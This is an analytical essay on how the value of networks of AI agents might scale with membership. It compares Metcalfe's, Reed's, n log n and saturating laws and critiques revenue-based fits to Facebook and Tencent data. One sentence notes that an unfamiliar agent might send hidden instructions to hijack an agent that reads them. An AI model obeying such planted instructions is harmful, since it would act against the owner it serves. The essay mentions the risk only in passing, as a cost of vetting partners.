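# How the value of connected AI agents grows with their number, and whether it favours a single winner

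## What is being estimated, and the candidate growth laws

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages with people or other programs. An agent that books a trip, for instance, searches for flights, compares them, fills in the forms and pays. It may also ask a hotel's agent for a late check-in, or pay another program for a translation. Agents that can deal with one another in this way form a network, which may be worth more than the same agents would be worth apart. How fast that extra value grows as agents join affects how AI companies compete. One company's network may outgrow all the others if a network with twice the members is far more attractive to each member, but several networks can probably coexist if it is only slightly more attractive.

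Economists say a good has a network effect when its value to one consumer rises with the total number of other consumers (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*). The standard example is the telephone, which is useless to its owner until somebody else has one.

Two agents are fully connected when each can find the other, exchange messages with it and complete a transaction without a person relaying anything between them. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes assistant agents, which act for a consumer, from service agents, which act for a business. When it was written, few public products of either kind could interact with the other kind. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus answered customers in ordinary language but offered no interface to outside agents. General-purpose agents from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft got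 around such gaps by pointing and clicking through websites designed for people.

That takes a shared protocol, meaning agreed rules for how programs exchange messages. Rothschild and colleagues cite Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol as early candidates. It also takes permission, because a provider may confine its assistant to approved shops even when the assistant could technically bargain with any shop. *The Agentic Economy* calls the confined arrangement an "agentic walled garden" and the unconfined one a "web of agents".

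Work on the protocols has moved quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), an open agent standards body launched in December 2025, counted 305 member organisations on 22 October 2026. A month later, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on common protocols. But joining a standards body is easy, and neither report indicates how much trade passes between agents with different owners.

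### Three quantities under one name

People who talk about the value of many agents working together may mean any of three things.

One quantity to estimate is the output of an agent team, which is several agents that one owner runs on one task. The natural measure is how many tasks the team finishes, or how good its answers are, compared with a single agent. The owner decides how many agents to run, pays for all of them and keeps the whole result. The agents don't choose to join, so even if output rises steeply with their number, outsiders have no reason to sign up.

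Another quantity to estimate is the value of an agent ecosystem, in which agents with different owners can find, message and trade with one another. Each owner decides separately whether to join, and considers only its own benefit. But joining also benefits everyone else in the ecosystem, which creates the network effect and any pull towards a single winner.

The last is the gain from interconnection, or linking two existing networks so that members of each can deal with members of the other. If V(n) is the total value of a network to its n members, linking a network of m members to one of n creates a gain of V(m + n) − V(m) − V(n). Subtracting both earlier values matters a good deal (see the numbers below), because members who already had a network add less new value than newcomers who had none.

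### Total value, member value and elasticity

V(n) is the total value of a network with n members. Member value, V(n)/n, is the average value a member gets from belonging to it. An investor pricing a whole network cares about total value, but a firm deciding which of two networks to join compares member values, so member value is the relevant quantity for judging which network wins.

The elasticity of total value, (n/V) × (dV/dn), is the percentage by which total value V rises when the number of members n rises by one per cent. At an elasticity of 1, total value grows at the same rate as membership, so member value stays flat. Member value rises with size if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

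All this assumes that V can be measured. IEEE Spectrum's *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006) concedes that the notion of value in this field is "inevitably somewhat vague". Aral and colleagues measured it for social media as the amount of money users would accept to deactivate an account for a month. Across surveys of 19,923 American users, the averages ran from $78 a month for X to $101 for Facebook. Only 8.1 to 23.7 per cent of that value came from users' direct connections. Most of a platform's value to a user may therefore depend little on whom the user knows there, and a count of possible links could badly misjudge the total. The equivalent measure for agents would be how much money an owner would accept to take its agents off a network for a month.

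### The candidate laws

The linear law is named after the broadcaster David Sarnoff. Total value is proportional to n, as with a radio station whose listeners don't interact. The value to each member stays constant as n grows, so strictly speaking such a network has no network effect.

Under the quadratic law, or Metcalfe's law, total value grows in proportion to n² and member value in proportion to n. A network of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the law follows if every pair is worth the same. Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet standard for linking computers, used the idea around 1980 to sell network cards.

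Under the n log n law, total value grows as n times the logarithm of n. The argument for it is that members care much more about some contacts than about others. Andrew Odlyzko, its best-known proponent, e-mailed colleagues about a paper he had written with Benjamin Tilly, which was meant to refute Metcalfe's law and give a better estimate (Odlyzko 2005, *FYI*). The following year, he and Tilly made the case with Bob Briscoe in *IEEE Spectrum*.

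David Reed's exponential law counts possible groups instead of pairs. A network of n members has 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, so its total value grows roughly as 2ⁿ if each one is worth something.

The last candidates are saturating laws, in which value levels off beyond some size. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting the Limits of Networks* gives the example of an average American telephone user, who would gain little if everyone in China and India suddenly acquired a telephone. Member value levels off in that example, but total value would still rise with every new subscriber who benefits from having a line. Total value levels off only when newcomers add no value for anyone, including themselves, or when their gains come at the expense of existing members.

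The laws separate clearly when a network grows from 1,000 members to 2,000:

| Law | Total value rises by a factor of | Member value changes by a factor of | Elasticity of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Sarnoff) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| n log n (Odlyzko, Briscoe) | about 2.2 | about 1.1 | 1 + 1/ln n, or 1.14 at n = 1,000 |
| Quadratic (Metcalfe) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential (Reed) | about 10³⁰¹ | about half of that | n ln 2, or 693 at n = 1,000 |
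| Saturating, member value level | close to 2 | close to 1 | falls towards 1 |
| Saturating, total value level | close to 1 | close to ½ | falls towards 0 |

Reed's law (the exponential row) cannot literally describe any large network, because ten new members would multiply total value by 1,024 whether the network started with a thousand members or a million. At most, it could hold for very small groups.

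The 2ⁿ law has nonetheless reappeared in work on agents. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *ANet Patu-1* that a network of agents that keeps regrouping itself can reach the 2ⁿ regime. They measure value with a score from 0 to 1 for the design of a collaboration protocol. The score is a weighted average of six features, and the heaviest weight, 0.30, goes to "value scaling", where a design gets the top mark for having sub-networks that form groups. They use 2ⁿ as a label for designs in which any subset of agents could form a coalition. The study does not show earnings, savings or output growing as 2ⁿ, so it provides no evidence about economic value.

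The quadratic law has a better pedigree, but its inventor made modest claims for it. In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, a reply to his critics, Metcalfe (2006) wrote that the law "has never been evaluated numerically, certainly not by me". He thought it applied mostly to small networks approaching critical mass, the size at which benefits overtake costs. If each connection costs C, total cost is C × N. If value is A × N², where A is a constant, the two are equal at N = C/A. Ethernet cards sold for $5,000 in 1980 and $1,000 in 1982, so if A was $50, critical mass fell from 100 users to 20. This argument needs value to outgrow cost near critical mass, but it provides very little evidence about the value of the millionth user. Metcalfe suggested that A might decline in large networks, perhaps fast enough to outweigh the growth in N². A referee of the *Spectrum*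 article went further in the blog post *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law*, arguing that in many networks spam and message volume eventually make total value fall, which would mean a negative elasticity.

Some economic models of AI assume that value grows with the square of the number of agents. The *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) cites Metcalfe's law and multiplies a society's output by 1 + ηp², where p is the number of agents per head of population and η sets the strength of the effect. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which compares China and the United States, uses the same term. Because these models assume the quadratic law, their results are not evidence for it. Doubling p also quadruples only the ηp² term, not output. If η is 0.5, going from one agent per ten people to two raises the multiplier only from 1.005 to 1.02.

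The linear and n log n laws are the hardest to tell apart. At 1,000 members, their elasticities are 1 and about 1.14, and the gap narrows to 0.07 at a million members. As membership grows from a thousand to a million, total value rises by a factor of 1,000 under the linear law and 2,000 under n log n. Prices, products and the kind of people who join also change during that growth, and any of these could easily account for a factor of two. The quadratic law would give a factor of a million, so good data should be able to confirm it or rule it out.

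Linking two separate networks of 1,000 members each adds nothing to their combined value under the linear law, adds about 10 per cent under n log n, and doubles it under the quadratic law. If one of the networks instead recruited 1,000 people who had no network before, its total value would rise by 120 per cent under n log n and by 300 per cent under the quadratic law.

A market tips when it moves to one dominant network because each new member makes that network more attractive to the next. The growth law determines how strong this effect is. Under the quadratic law, a network with 1,000 members offers half as much value per member as a rival with 2,000; under n log n, it offers 91 per cent as much. Whether the market tips also depends on how much customers differ in what they want and how hard or expensive it is for them to switch.

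Multi-homing, the use of several competing networks or suppliers at once, weakens the pull of a larger network, because members can join it without leaving a smaller one. For example, a restaurant might list its service agent on every marketplace that accepts it. Aral and colleagues found that people valued a contact more on one social media platform when they were also linked to that contact on another, which suggests that the platforms partly complement each other.

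### What counts as a member

Every formula above depends on n, which was easy to count for telephones but is not for agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used products, each of which may have any number of copies running at once. *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), quotes China Mobile's chief engineer Wang Xiaoyun as expecting network connections to grow from the hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions or even trillions. However, her count includes data, models and software skills as well as agents.

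Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026, shows how much the choice of unit can matter. It advertised 1.5 million agents. According to Fortune (2026), the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each, and no mechanism for checking whether an "agent" was an AI. Gal Nagli of Wiz told CTech that anyone could create millions of agents "with a simple loop command". Counting agents instead of owners inflates total value by a factor of 88 under the linear law, about 129 under n log n and roughly 7,800 under the quadratic law, so padding the count has a larger effect under steeper laws.

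Counting the wrong unit can also distort the elasticity. Suppose total value grows with the square of the number of owners. The number of owners doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, and each goes from running 10 agents to 20. Value quadruples, but so does the number of agents, from 10,000 to 40,000. An analyst who counts agents will measure an elasticity of 1 and report a linear law. For an ecosystem, the owner is usually the better unit, since owners hold the budgets and decide whether to join. Science and Technology Daily reports that a registry of agent identities was launched at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. Such a registry would help analysts count identities, but would not by itself show how many independent owners they belong to.

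The simplest way to measure a team's size is to count its running copies, but copies of one model tend to know the same things and make the same mistakes. Effective team size, the number of fully independent agents that would supply as much information as the actual team, corrects for this overlap. In a small example from Yuan and colleagues, copies of a strong model with identical instructions kept proposing the same centrally coordinated design, and their score showed no upward trend as copies were added. Copies of a much weaker model, each told to reason from a different discipline, scored 0.30 with one agent and the maximum of 1.0 with six. This result overstates the benefit of diversity, because the disciplines were chosen to cover all six features in the score between them. But the weaker agents also all ran on one model, so whether a copy adds anything seems to depend on its instructions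 and information as well as on the underlying model.

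## The assumptions that produce each law

Most of the growth laws come from one simple model and differ only in how quickly partners become less useful. For each member of a network, the most useful of the other members is worth 1, and the k-th most useful is worth 1/kˢ. The exponent s measures how unequal these partners are. If s is 0, they are all worth the same. If s is 1, the hundredth partner is worth a hundredth as much as the best one, and if s is 2, a ten-thousandth as much.

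Member value is the sum over the other n − 1 members:

v(n) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … + 1/(n − 1)ˢ

Total value is n times that, provided every member has a ranking of the same shape. Different members can still have different favourites.

With s = 0, every term is 1, so member value is n − 1 and total value is n(n − 1), which is Metcalfe's law. With s = 1, growing from 1,000 members to 2,000 adds a thousand terms that sum to only about 0.69, and doubling again to 4,000 adds about 0.69 more. Because member value rises by about the same amount with each doubling, it grows as log n, and total value grows as n log n. With s above 1, the terms shrink so fast that their sum stays below a fixed limit, so member value levels off and total value grows linearly.

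| s | Member value at n = 1,000 | Member value at n = 2,000 | Total value rises by a factor of | Growth of total value in large networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 1,999 | 4.00 | n² |
| 0.5 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 2.85 | n^1.5 |
| 1 | 7.48 | 8.18 | 2.19 | n log n |
| 1.5 | 2.55 | 2.57 | 2.01 | linear |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 2.00 | linear |

Only the growth rates are comparable between rows, because the model sets the best partner's value at 1 in all of them. A network with s = 2 could be worth more than one with s = 0 if its best partnerships were valuable enough.

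Small differences in s around 1 matter over long stretches of growth. As a network grows from a thousand members to a million, member value rises by a factor of 2.9 if s is 0.9, 1.9 if s is 1 and 1.4 if s is 1.1. At s = 1.1, member value has a ceiling of about 10.6, but a network of a million has reached only three-quarters of it. So member value can have a ceiling and still be rising at any size a real network is likely to reach.

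### From Metcalfe's slide to Zipf's law

Metcalfe used a slide in his sales pitch around 1980 that the writer George Gilder named "Metcalfe's law" in *Forbes* in 1993. Metcalfe recalled that Ethernet in the 1980s let people share printers and disks and exchange e-mail. In an office with twenty computers, most users might want to reach most of the others, so s near 0 is a reasonable guess for the networks he was selling.

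His sales pitch did not really need the assumption that all partners are equally valuable, though. Even with s = 1, doubling a network from 10 members to 20 multiplies total value by 2.5, while the cost of the cards only doubles. Under the n log n law, doubling a network multiplies its value by more when the network is small, which makes the law harder to tell from the quadratic law there.

In their IEEE Spectrum article, Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly challenged the assumption that all partners are equally valuable, which they called the big "if". They argued that people never use most of the possible connections in a network as large as the internet (quoted in the 2006 blog post *Metcalfe's Law overestimates value*). They acknowledged that Metcalfe himself had already made this objection.

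Their alternative relies on Zipf's law, under which the most common word in a long text appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly applied the same pattern to an e-mail inbox. They ranked correspondents by the number of messages they send and gave the k-th a value of 1/k. For each of the n members, the values of everyone else in the network add up to roughly log n, so the total value is roughly n log n. In the ranked-partner model, this is the case s = 1.

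It is plausible that some partners are worth much more to a member than others. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2006) lists city sizes, earthquakes and personal fortunes among the many quantities that appear to follow power laws, of which Zipf's law is an example. But a power law can have any exponent, and n log n needs an exponent of exactly 1. The inbox example also measures value by message counts, though two messages exchanged with a surgeon may matter more than thousands exchanged with a colleague. Zipf's law is also doubtful far down the ranking. If someone's most frequent correspondent sends 1,000 e-mails a year, the ten-thousandth should send one every ten years, but most people probably have no ten-thousandth correspondent. If contacts stop beyond some fixed rank, member value levels off whatever s is.

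The online essay *Metcalfe's Law* goes further, calling the arguments of Odlyzko and Tilly "quite poor" and citing company data in favour of the quadratic law. Still, it concedes that networks may have to become enormous before the effect matters economically. The theoretical criticism gives some reason to doubt n log n as an exact formula, but it doesn't justify assuming that all partners are equally valuable, which is a much stronger assumption than Zipf's law.

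Metcalfe's 2006 reply to his critics limited his n² law mostly to small networks. He complained that they hadn't fitted n log n to data any more than he had fitted n², and challenged them to prove theirs "with some real network sizes and values". The demand was fair, but it applied equally to his own law, which he said he would stick with in the meantime. His more interesting suggestion was that the law might hold again inside a larger network. On this view, each social network on the internet forms around a shared interest and has its own members, cost of joining and value per connection, so n should be the number of people who share the interest. The size of the whole internet matters much less.

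### The order in which partners join

The ranked-partner model also implicitly assumes that everyone's best partners have already joined. It values the best partner at 1 in a network of any size and places every newcomer at the bottom of the ranking.

Suppose instead that people join in random order, and that S of M potential members have joined. At every rank, a fraction (S − 1)/(M − 1) of members' useful partners will, on average, be in the network. Member value therefore rises in proportion to S and total value in proportion to S², whatever the value of s. With s = 1 and a million potential members, a random thousand would give each member a value of only 0.014, compared with 7.48 if the best partners had joined first. But doubling the random network would double member value, and total value would keep growing quadratically until all million had joined.

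A reader's comment under *On the refutation of Metcalfe's law* attributes a version of this argument to an MIT professor named Staelin, who used it in the business case for a satellite network. He defined value as the number of subscribers, S, times the chance that a subscriber could reach the organisation it wanted, S/M, which gives S²/M. According to the commenter, people promptly pointed out that this ignores how relationships cluster and influence who subscribes. Growth in a real network probably falls somewhere between members joining at random and the best partners joining first.

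*Metcalfe's Law Revisited* (Nosovicki, 2016) derives the same formula from an imagined family on Skype. Skype's value to the family is proportional to the square of the number of relatives who use it, divided by the size of the family, and strangers on Skype don't affect it. Once every relative has joined, value can grow only linearly, as the family grows or other families sign up. The note is loosely argued (it calls quadratic growth "exponential" in places), but the conclusion about linear growth follows from its assumptions.

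Quadratic growth in a young network is therefore weak evidence that its members value one another equally. The network may simply be filling up.

### Noise, redundancy and limited attention

The laws described so far assume that a newcomer may add little value to a network but never reduces it. Brad Templeton, who refereed the *Spectrum* article, argued in *The Opposite of Metcalfe's Law* that newcomers can also make mailing lists and newsgroups worse. Spam is part of the problem, but good messages multiply too, and nobody can handle 500 well-reasoned opinions on a topic, "no matter how good they are".

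A simple example shows how this changes the growth laws. Suppose s = 1 and each member's value falls by a thousandth of the value of their best partner for every other member in the network. Member value then rises until the network has about 1,000 members and falls after that, because the thousandth partner adds only as much value as it takes away. Total value keeps rising until there are about 5,000 members, because newcomers still gain more than existing members lose. An operator that takes a share of total value would therefore keep recruiting long after existing members wanted it to stop.

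Templeton also considered communities where people go to ask questions. Their total value would grow quadratically if every member had questions and the chance of getting an answer rose in proportion to membership. But members tend to know the same things. Suppose each member other than the asker has an independent 1 per cent chance of knowing the answer. Going from 10 members to 20 raises the chance of an answer from about 9 to 17 per cent, so growth starts out close to quadratic. With 500 members the chance is already 99 per cent, so more members hardly improve it. Total value then grows linearly at best, because newcomers still have questions to ask but can answer almost none that existing members couldn't.

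Filtering can postpone the decline. Moderators and voting systems hide most messages so that readers see only the best, and Templeton came to think that the most valuable tools show people less of a network. He added that a heavily filtered network works more like a publication, where an editor or program picks what everyone reads. A magazine's letters page gets neither worse nor much better as circulation grows. He accepted that telephone networks had largely escaped the problem, and concluded that no single law covers all networks.

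### What simulated networks can show

In *On the Value of a Social Network*, Chalasani (2008) tried to determine by simulation how a network's value grows with its number of nodes, n. Chalasani generated networks of up to about 100 nodes, counted how many others each node was linked to, and took the sum as the network's value. In random networks, where links form by chance, this value fell between n log n and n².

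How fast the number of links grows depends on how the chance of a link between two nodes changes as the network grows. If that chance stays the same, the number of links grows as n², where n is the number of nodes. If it falls so that each node keeps the same average number of links, the total grows linearly. If it falls more slowly than that, the growth rate is somewhere in between.

The calculated values for scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few, are exactly 2n: 60 for 30 nodes, 120 for 60 and 200 for 100. Chalasani also reported that n log n fits these networks, but it matches only at 100 nodes, because the base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2. At 30 nodes, n log n would be 44. A network that gains one link with each new node would produce this linear pattern.

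The case is a little better for small-world networks, in which most links are local and a few are long-distance shortcuts. In one set of runs, value rose by a factor of 2.9 as the network grew from 40 nodes to 100. Linear growth would have given 2.5, and n log n would have given 3.1. But we can't conclude much about large networks from a range of 40 to 100 nodes, and counting links assumes that all links are equally valuable, which is the point in dispute.

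Wang, Wang and Jiang (2023), in *Emergence of Metcalfe's Law*, built a more general model, in which value is the amount of data members send multiplied by the distance it travels. One exponent governs how many contacts members have, and another governs how many of those contacts receive a given message. If each member sends data at a fixed rate and both exponents are below 1, total value grows with the square of the number of members, because the average member reaches a fixed share of the network. With both exponents at 0.5, a member sends its data to about a ninth of all members on average, whether there are a thousand of them or a million. When the exponents are high, a typical member has only a few contacts however large the network becomes, and if those contacts are also nearby, total value grows linearly.

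This model makes the condition for quadratic growth unusually clear. Each member must send messages to a fixed share of the others, here a ninth, and few people could do that in a network of a million. The model's measure of value is less convincing because it counts all traffic, including spam.

### Why counting groups overstates value

Reed (1999), in *That Sneaky Exponential*, answered the objection that people never use most of their connections by arguing that a connection can be valuable as an option. For example, people buy telephones that can call only the emergency services, and hope never to use them. Reed then wrote total value as aN + bN² + c2ᴺ, where the terms stand for services to individuals, dealings between pairs and the activities of groups. However small c is, the last term dwarfs the others as N grows.

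The argument works only if c, the average value of a possible group, is the same in a huge network as in a tiny one. But the number of possible groups soon exceeds what members could use. In a network of just 30 people, each person belongs to about 537 million possible groups, and spending one minute on each would take more than a thousand years. An emergency line is also an unusual option because it reaches the one contact a person may need most, whereas the option to form a group with 14 particular strangers is worth almost nothing.

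Reed's exponential growth disappears if each member's groups are ranked by usefulness, as the earlier model ranks partners. A member of a 1,000-strong network belongs to about 2⁹⁹⁹ possible groups. If the most useful is worth 1 and the k-th most useful 1/k, following Zipf's law, their combined value to the member is about 693, close to the natural logarithm of the number of groups (about 692). This value doubles when the network doubles, so total value across all members grows quadratically. With any steeper ranking, total value grows linearly.

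Reed conceded that what members spend on a network cannot grow exponentially, because their total money and attention grow only in proportion to their number. He expected group activities to take a rising share of that money and attention from broadcasts and one-to-one dealings. This prediction about which services win within a network may well be right, even though his law fails as a measure of what the whole network is worth.

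Limited attention also slows the growth predicted by the quadratic law. The P2P Foundation's *Reed's Law* page cites the research behind Dunbar's number. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated from primate brain sizes that people can maintain about 150 close relationships. If each member can manage only 150 partners, total value cannot exceed 150n, even if all partners are equally valuable. It grows quadratically up to about 150 members and linearly after that.

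### What changes when the members are AI agents

No one seems to have measured s for AI agents, so for now any answer has to be reasoned from the model, which supports arguments in both directions.

Easier search could lower s. A traveller tends to go back to a hotel she knows because comparing 500 others is tedious, but an assistant agent could ask all 500 for their terms. Obscure sellers would then be worth more relative to familiar ones. Online shops have already had a similar effect. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly calculated from Zipf's law that an online music store with 735,000 titles would earn about a third of its revenue from the 720,000 or so that a traditional shop doesn't stock.

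Agents can also deal with far more partners than people can, but this adds little value when s is high, because the extra partners have little to offer. Raising the limit from 150 partners to 100,000 multiplies member value by 667 if s is 0, but only by about 2.2 if s is 1, and adds less than half a per cent if s is 2.

Additional sellers will often have little to offer, because sellers are substitutes. The ranked-partner model adds up the values of all partners, but a traveller needs only one room. Suppose hotels' offers are spread evenly between worthless (0) and perfect (1). On average, the best of 10 offers will be worth 0.91 and the best of 100 will be worth 0.99, so the other 900 hotels in a network of 1,000 can add at most 0.01. For purchases like this, an agent's ability to query everyone brings member value to its ceiling sooner without raising it.

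Redundancy among copies of one model could raise s, since a thousand copies with the same instructions will mostly repeat the first one's answer. This matters most in an agent team, where the owner wants information or finished work. In an ecosystem, copies of one model can still be valuable to one another if their owners sell different things. For example, two hotels' agents may reason identically but offer different rooms. So even strong redundancy inside teams would not show that an ecosystem's value levels off early.

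Agents also have to check strangers, and may be worse off than people in this respect. An unfamiliar agent might be a fraud, or might send hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent that reads them. Because sending messages costs an agent's owner very little, spam could be heavier than on any mailing list, although receiving agents can also filter it cheaply.

Suppose checking a partner costs c, measured as a fraction of what the best partner is worth. A member will deal only with partners worth more than c. If s is 1 and c is a hundredth, a member has about 100 partners, and member value is 4.2 after subtracting the cost of checking them. Cutting c to a thousandth raises the number of partners to about 1,000 and member value to 6.5, an increase of 55 per cent. If s is 2, which makes partners less equal, the same cut raises member value by only 9 per cent. Shared identity checks or reputation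 records, which lower c, would therefore be worth most in ecosystems where partners are fairly equal. As long as c is above zero and partners are at all unequal, there is a size beyond which new members are not worth checking. Beyond that size, member value stops rising and total value grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

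## What company and usage records show

Theory leaves open how steeply total value rises with n, so researchers have tried to estimate this from records of real networks. They plot some measure of value against the number of users, fit each growth law to the points and see which curve comes closest. They are looking for the exponent, the power of n to which total value is proportional, which is 1 for the linear law and 2 for the quadratic law. Most of these tests favour the quadratic law or something steeper. But the fitted exponents range from about 1 to almost 10 and change with the years and countries in the sample, so they probably reflect many factors besides network size.

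One of the first tests, *Empirical validation of Metcalfe's law* (Madureira, den Hartog and colleagues, 2013), used figures on internet use from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, rather than company accounts. It listed 13 "capabilities", or ways in which people turn information into economic value, and used a quadratic curve to describe how well each one does as access to information grows. Van Hove (2016), in *Testing Metcalfe's law*, re-examined the results and found that the quadratic law fits better than n log n, a ranking that Madureira and colleagues had not found. The Eurostat data concern users rather than a company's income, but they record what people do online, which is only indirect evidence of what it is worth to them.

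In 2013, Metcalfe tested his law on Facebook data from 2004 to 2013, using monthly active users as the network's size and annual revenue as its value. He adjusted a quadratic curve by eye, and it matched the data well. Zhang and Xu (2023) report in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law* that they and a colleague tested four laws in 2015 on Facebook and on Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging services QQ and WeChat. The quadratic law fitted best. Van Hove then removed Tencent revenue unrelated to social networking and allowed for changes in service quality, which he measured by cost per user, and the quadratic law's lead grew.

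Unlike Facebook's users, Netflix's subscribers watch films and don't deal with one another. The linear law fits Netflix best and the quadratic law fits Facebook best, as the theory predicts. This supports such tests less than it seems to, because Netflix's revenue is the number of subscribers times the subscription price, so a linear fit mostly reflects a fairly stable price.

The essay *Metcalfe's Law* bases its case for the quadratic law on the Facebook and Tencent data. The law was a fair reading of the data up to about 2013, but it has since become much harder to defend.

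### Facebook and Tencent after 2013

Zhang and Xu extended the Facebook series to 2020 and the Tencent series to 2019. They kept revenue as the measure of value and monthly active users as the measure of size. For Tencent, they added the users of QQ to the users of WeChat, so anyone with both accounts counts twice. Each law has one adjustable number, a, as in V = a × n² or V = a × n³, and they chose the a that minimised the squared errors. They then divided the typical error by the gap between the company's highest and lowest annual revenue, which gives these percentages:

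| Law | Facebook, 2004–2013 | Facebook, 2004–2020 | Tencent, 2003–2016 | Tencent, 2003–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.56 | 14.84 | 11.11 | 16.85 |
| n log n | 9.00 | 14.32 | 10.37 | 16.43 |
| Square | 2.68 | 5.65 | 1.84 | 10.91 |
| Cube | 6.45 | 2.55 | 8.04 | 8.48 |
| Fourth power | 10.31 | 6.79 | 12.75 | 7.73 |

For Facebook, the square fits best when the data end in 2013 or earlier, and the cube fits best when they end in any year from 2014 through 2020. For Tencent, the cube becomes the best fit when the 2017 data are added, and the fourth power becomes the best fit when the 2019 data are added.

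Zhang and Xu suggest that very large networks gain value from the subgroups their members form, as Reed argued, so their value grows at a rate between n² and 2ⁿ. They add that Facebook's value may have started growing with n³ earlier because its users can see their friends' friends, which makes groups easier to start.

A law could get steeper as a network grows, so the switch to the cube does not refute this explanation by itself. But Zhang and Xu also fitted the laws to data from the professional network LinkedIn and the Chinese microblogging service Weibo, a few years at a time. Both are much smaller than Facebook, and both moved from n log n to the square. So all four companies moved to steeper laws over the same period, despite their very different sizes.

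In their 2015 study, Zhang and Xu also fitted an S-shaped curve to Facebook's user numbers. The curve fitted closely but predicted later growth poorly. It levelled off at 1.45 billion users, but Facebook had 2.80 billion in 2020. The refitted curve levels off at 3.03 billion.

The fitting method also gives the latest years most of the influence. A 10 per cent error in Facebook's 2020 revenue is $8.6 billion, which is more than its entire revenue in 2013. A curve that closely matches the last few years will therefore be judged the best fit almost regardless of how well it matches the first ten.

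### Size and time rise together

Between 2013 and 2020, Facebook's users rose from 1.23 billion to 2.80 billion, and its revenue rose from $7.87 billion to $85.97 billion. These figures give an apparent elasticity of about 2.9, which is why revenue fits the cube of the number of users. Revenue per user rose from $6.40 to $30.70 over the same years, but the totals don't show why.

The 2013 and 2020 figures fit a linear law exactly if revenue per user grew by 25 per cent a year because smartphones spread, targeting improved and advertisers moved their budgets away from newspapers. They also fit a quadratic law exactly, with 11 per cent a year of unrelated growth. An analyst with only these two series can't choose between the explanations.

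The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Let β be the true exponent, r the growth rate of users and g the rate at which revenue would grow if the number of users stood still (both continuously compounded). The fitted exponent is then

β + g/r

When r falls, the second term rises, even if nothing else changes. For example, a network might follow the linear law while its revenue per user grows by 20 per cent a year, regardless of how many users it has. If the number of users also grows by 20 per cent a year, total revenue grows by 44 per cent, and the network appears to follow the quadratic law. As the network runs out of people to sign up, user growth slows and the apparent exponent rises. It is 2.9 when user growth is 10 per cent a year, and above 10 when user growth is 2 per cent.

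The extreme case is Tencent's last two years, when its users fell from 1.91 billion in 2018 to 1.89 billion in 2019 while its revenue rose from $45.46 billion to $54.08 billion. The elasticity over that year is around −16. A law in which value rises with size cannot produce a negative elasticity. Even a law with crowding, in which members are better off when some others leave, would hardly predict a 19 per cent gain from losing 1 per cent of users. Zhang and Xu attribute the reversal to each user creating more value or to Tencent making more money from the same value. Either explanation could also account for much of the growth in earlier years, when users were rising too.

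Scala and Delmastro's *The explosive value of the networks* (2023) found what one would expect from this distortion. It fitted advertising revenue to user numbers for nine platforms in the United States between 2002 and 2021, and for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in several parts of the world. The exponent, estimated from the data, was 9.7 for Facebook in the United States, 7.9 for YouTube, 7.2 for Google and 3.1 for Reddit. For Meta it was 6.0 in the United States and 2.3 worldwide.

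An exponent of 9.7 means that 10 per cent more users bring in two and a half times the revenue, and doubling the number of users multiplies revenue by more than 800. This is not a credible measure of how much users benefit one another, because Facebook had already signed up a large part of the American public, so r was small there and the apparent exponent was huge.

In most of their series, Scala and Delmastro couldn't tell a power law from an exponential, because any steeply rising curve will fit when revenue multiplies while the number of users barely changes. They conclude that these platforms grow faster than Metcalfe's quadratic law predicts. But across the regions where Meta operates, income per head accounts for 79 per cent of the variation in the exponent. They read the exponent as a summary of how well a platform makes money from its users, which seems right, but Metcalfe's law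 describes a different quantity.

*Network Effects in Facebook*, a case study covering 2011 to 2017, also reports that value per user rose by more than Metcalfe's law implies, and infers strong network effects. The finding is sound, but it doesn't support that inference, because anything that raised revenue per user during those years would have produced the same result.

Galani and Anagnoste (2024), in *Measure of Network Effect on Social Media Platforms*, collected quarterly users and revenue for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn. Their model relates revenue per user to the number of users. They treat the intercept as what a user is worth alone and the slope as the network effect, so total revenue has one part proportional to the number of users and another proportional to its square. This is a sensible way to separate the two. But they ran the regressions only on periods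 when users and revenue per user moved closely together, which were the first 15 quarters of their data for Facebook, 19 for YouTube and 27 for LinkedIn. They attribute later changes to the platforms learning from their data. Choosing the periods this way more or less guarantees a strong relationship, so the results would be more helpful if the regressions covered every quarter.

### Revenue, service quality and mixed markets

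Revenue is also a poor measure of value, so controlling for time would not be enough. Social networks are generally free to users and earn their revenue from advertisers. Aral and colleagues found that Facebook was worth $101 a month to its average American user, or about $1,200 a year, while its worldwide revenue per user in 2020 was $30.70. The comparison is rough, because advertisers pay more than average to reach Americans, but users evidently get most of the value.

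Revenue can stand in for value if the two stay proportional, since both then grow with the same exponent. But the ratio between them changes. A young network may carry few advertisements while it recruits users, then sell more of them at higher prices, even though its audience gets no more out of the service. In 2020 revenue and value probably moved in opposite directions. Facebook reported that the pandemic had brought in many more users while demand for advertising and its price had fallen, at a time when seeing friends online was presumably worth more than usual.

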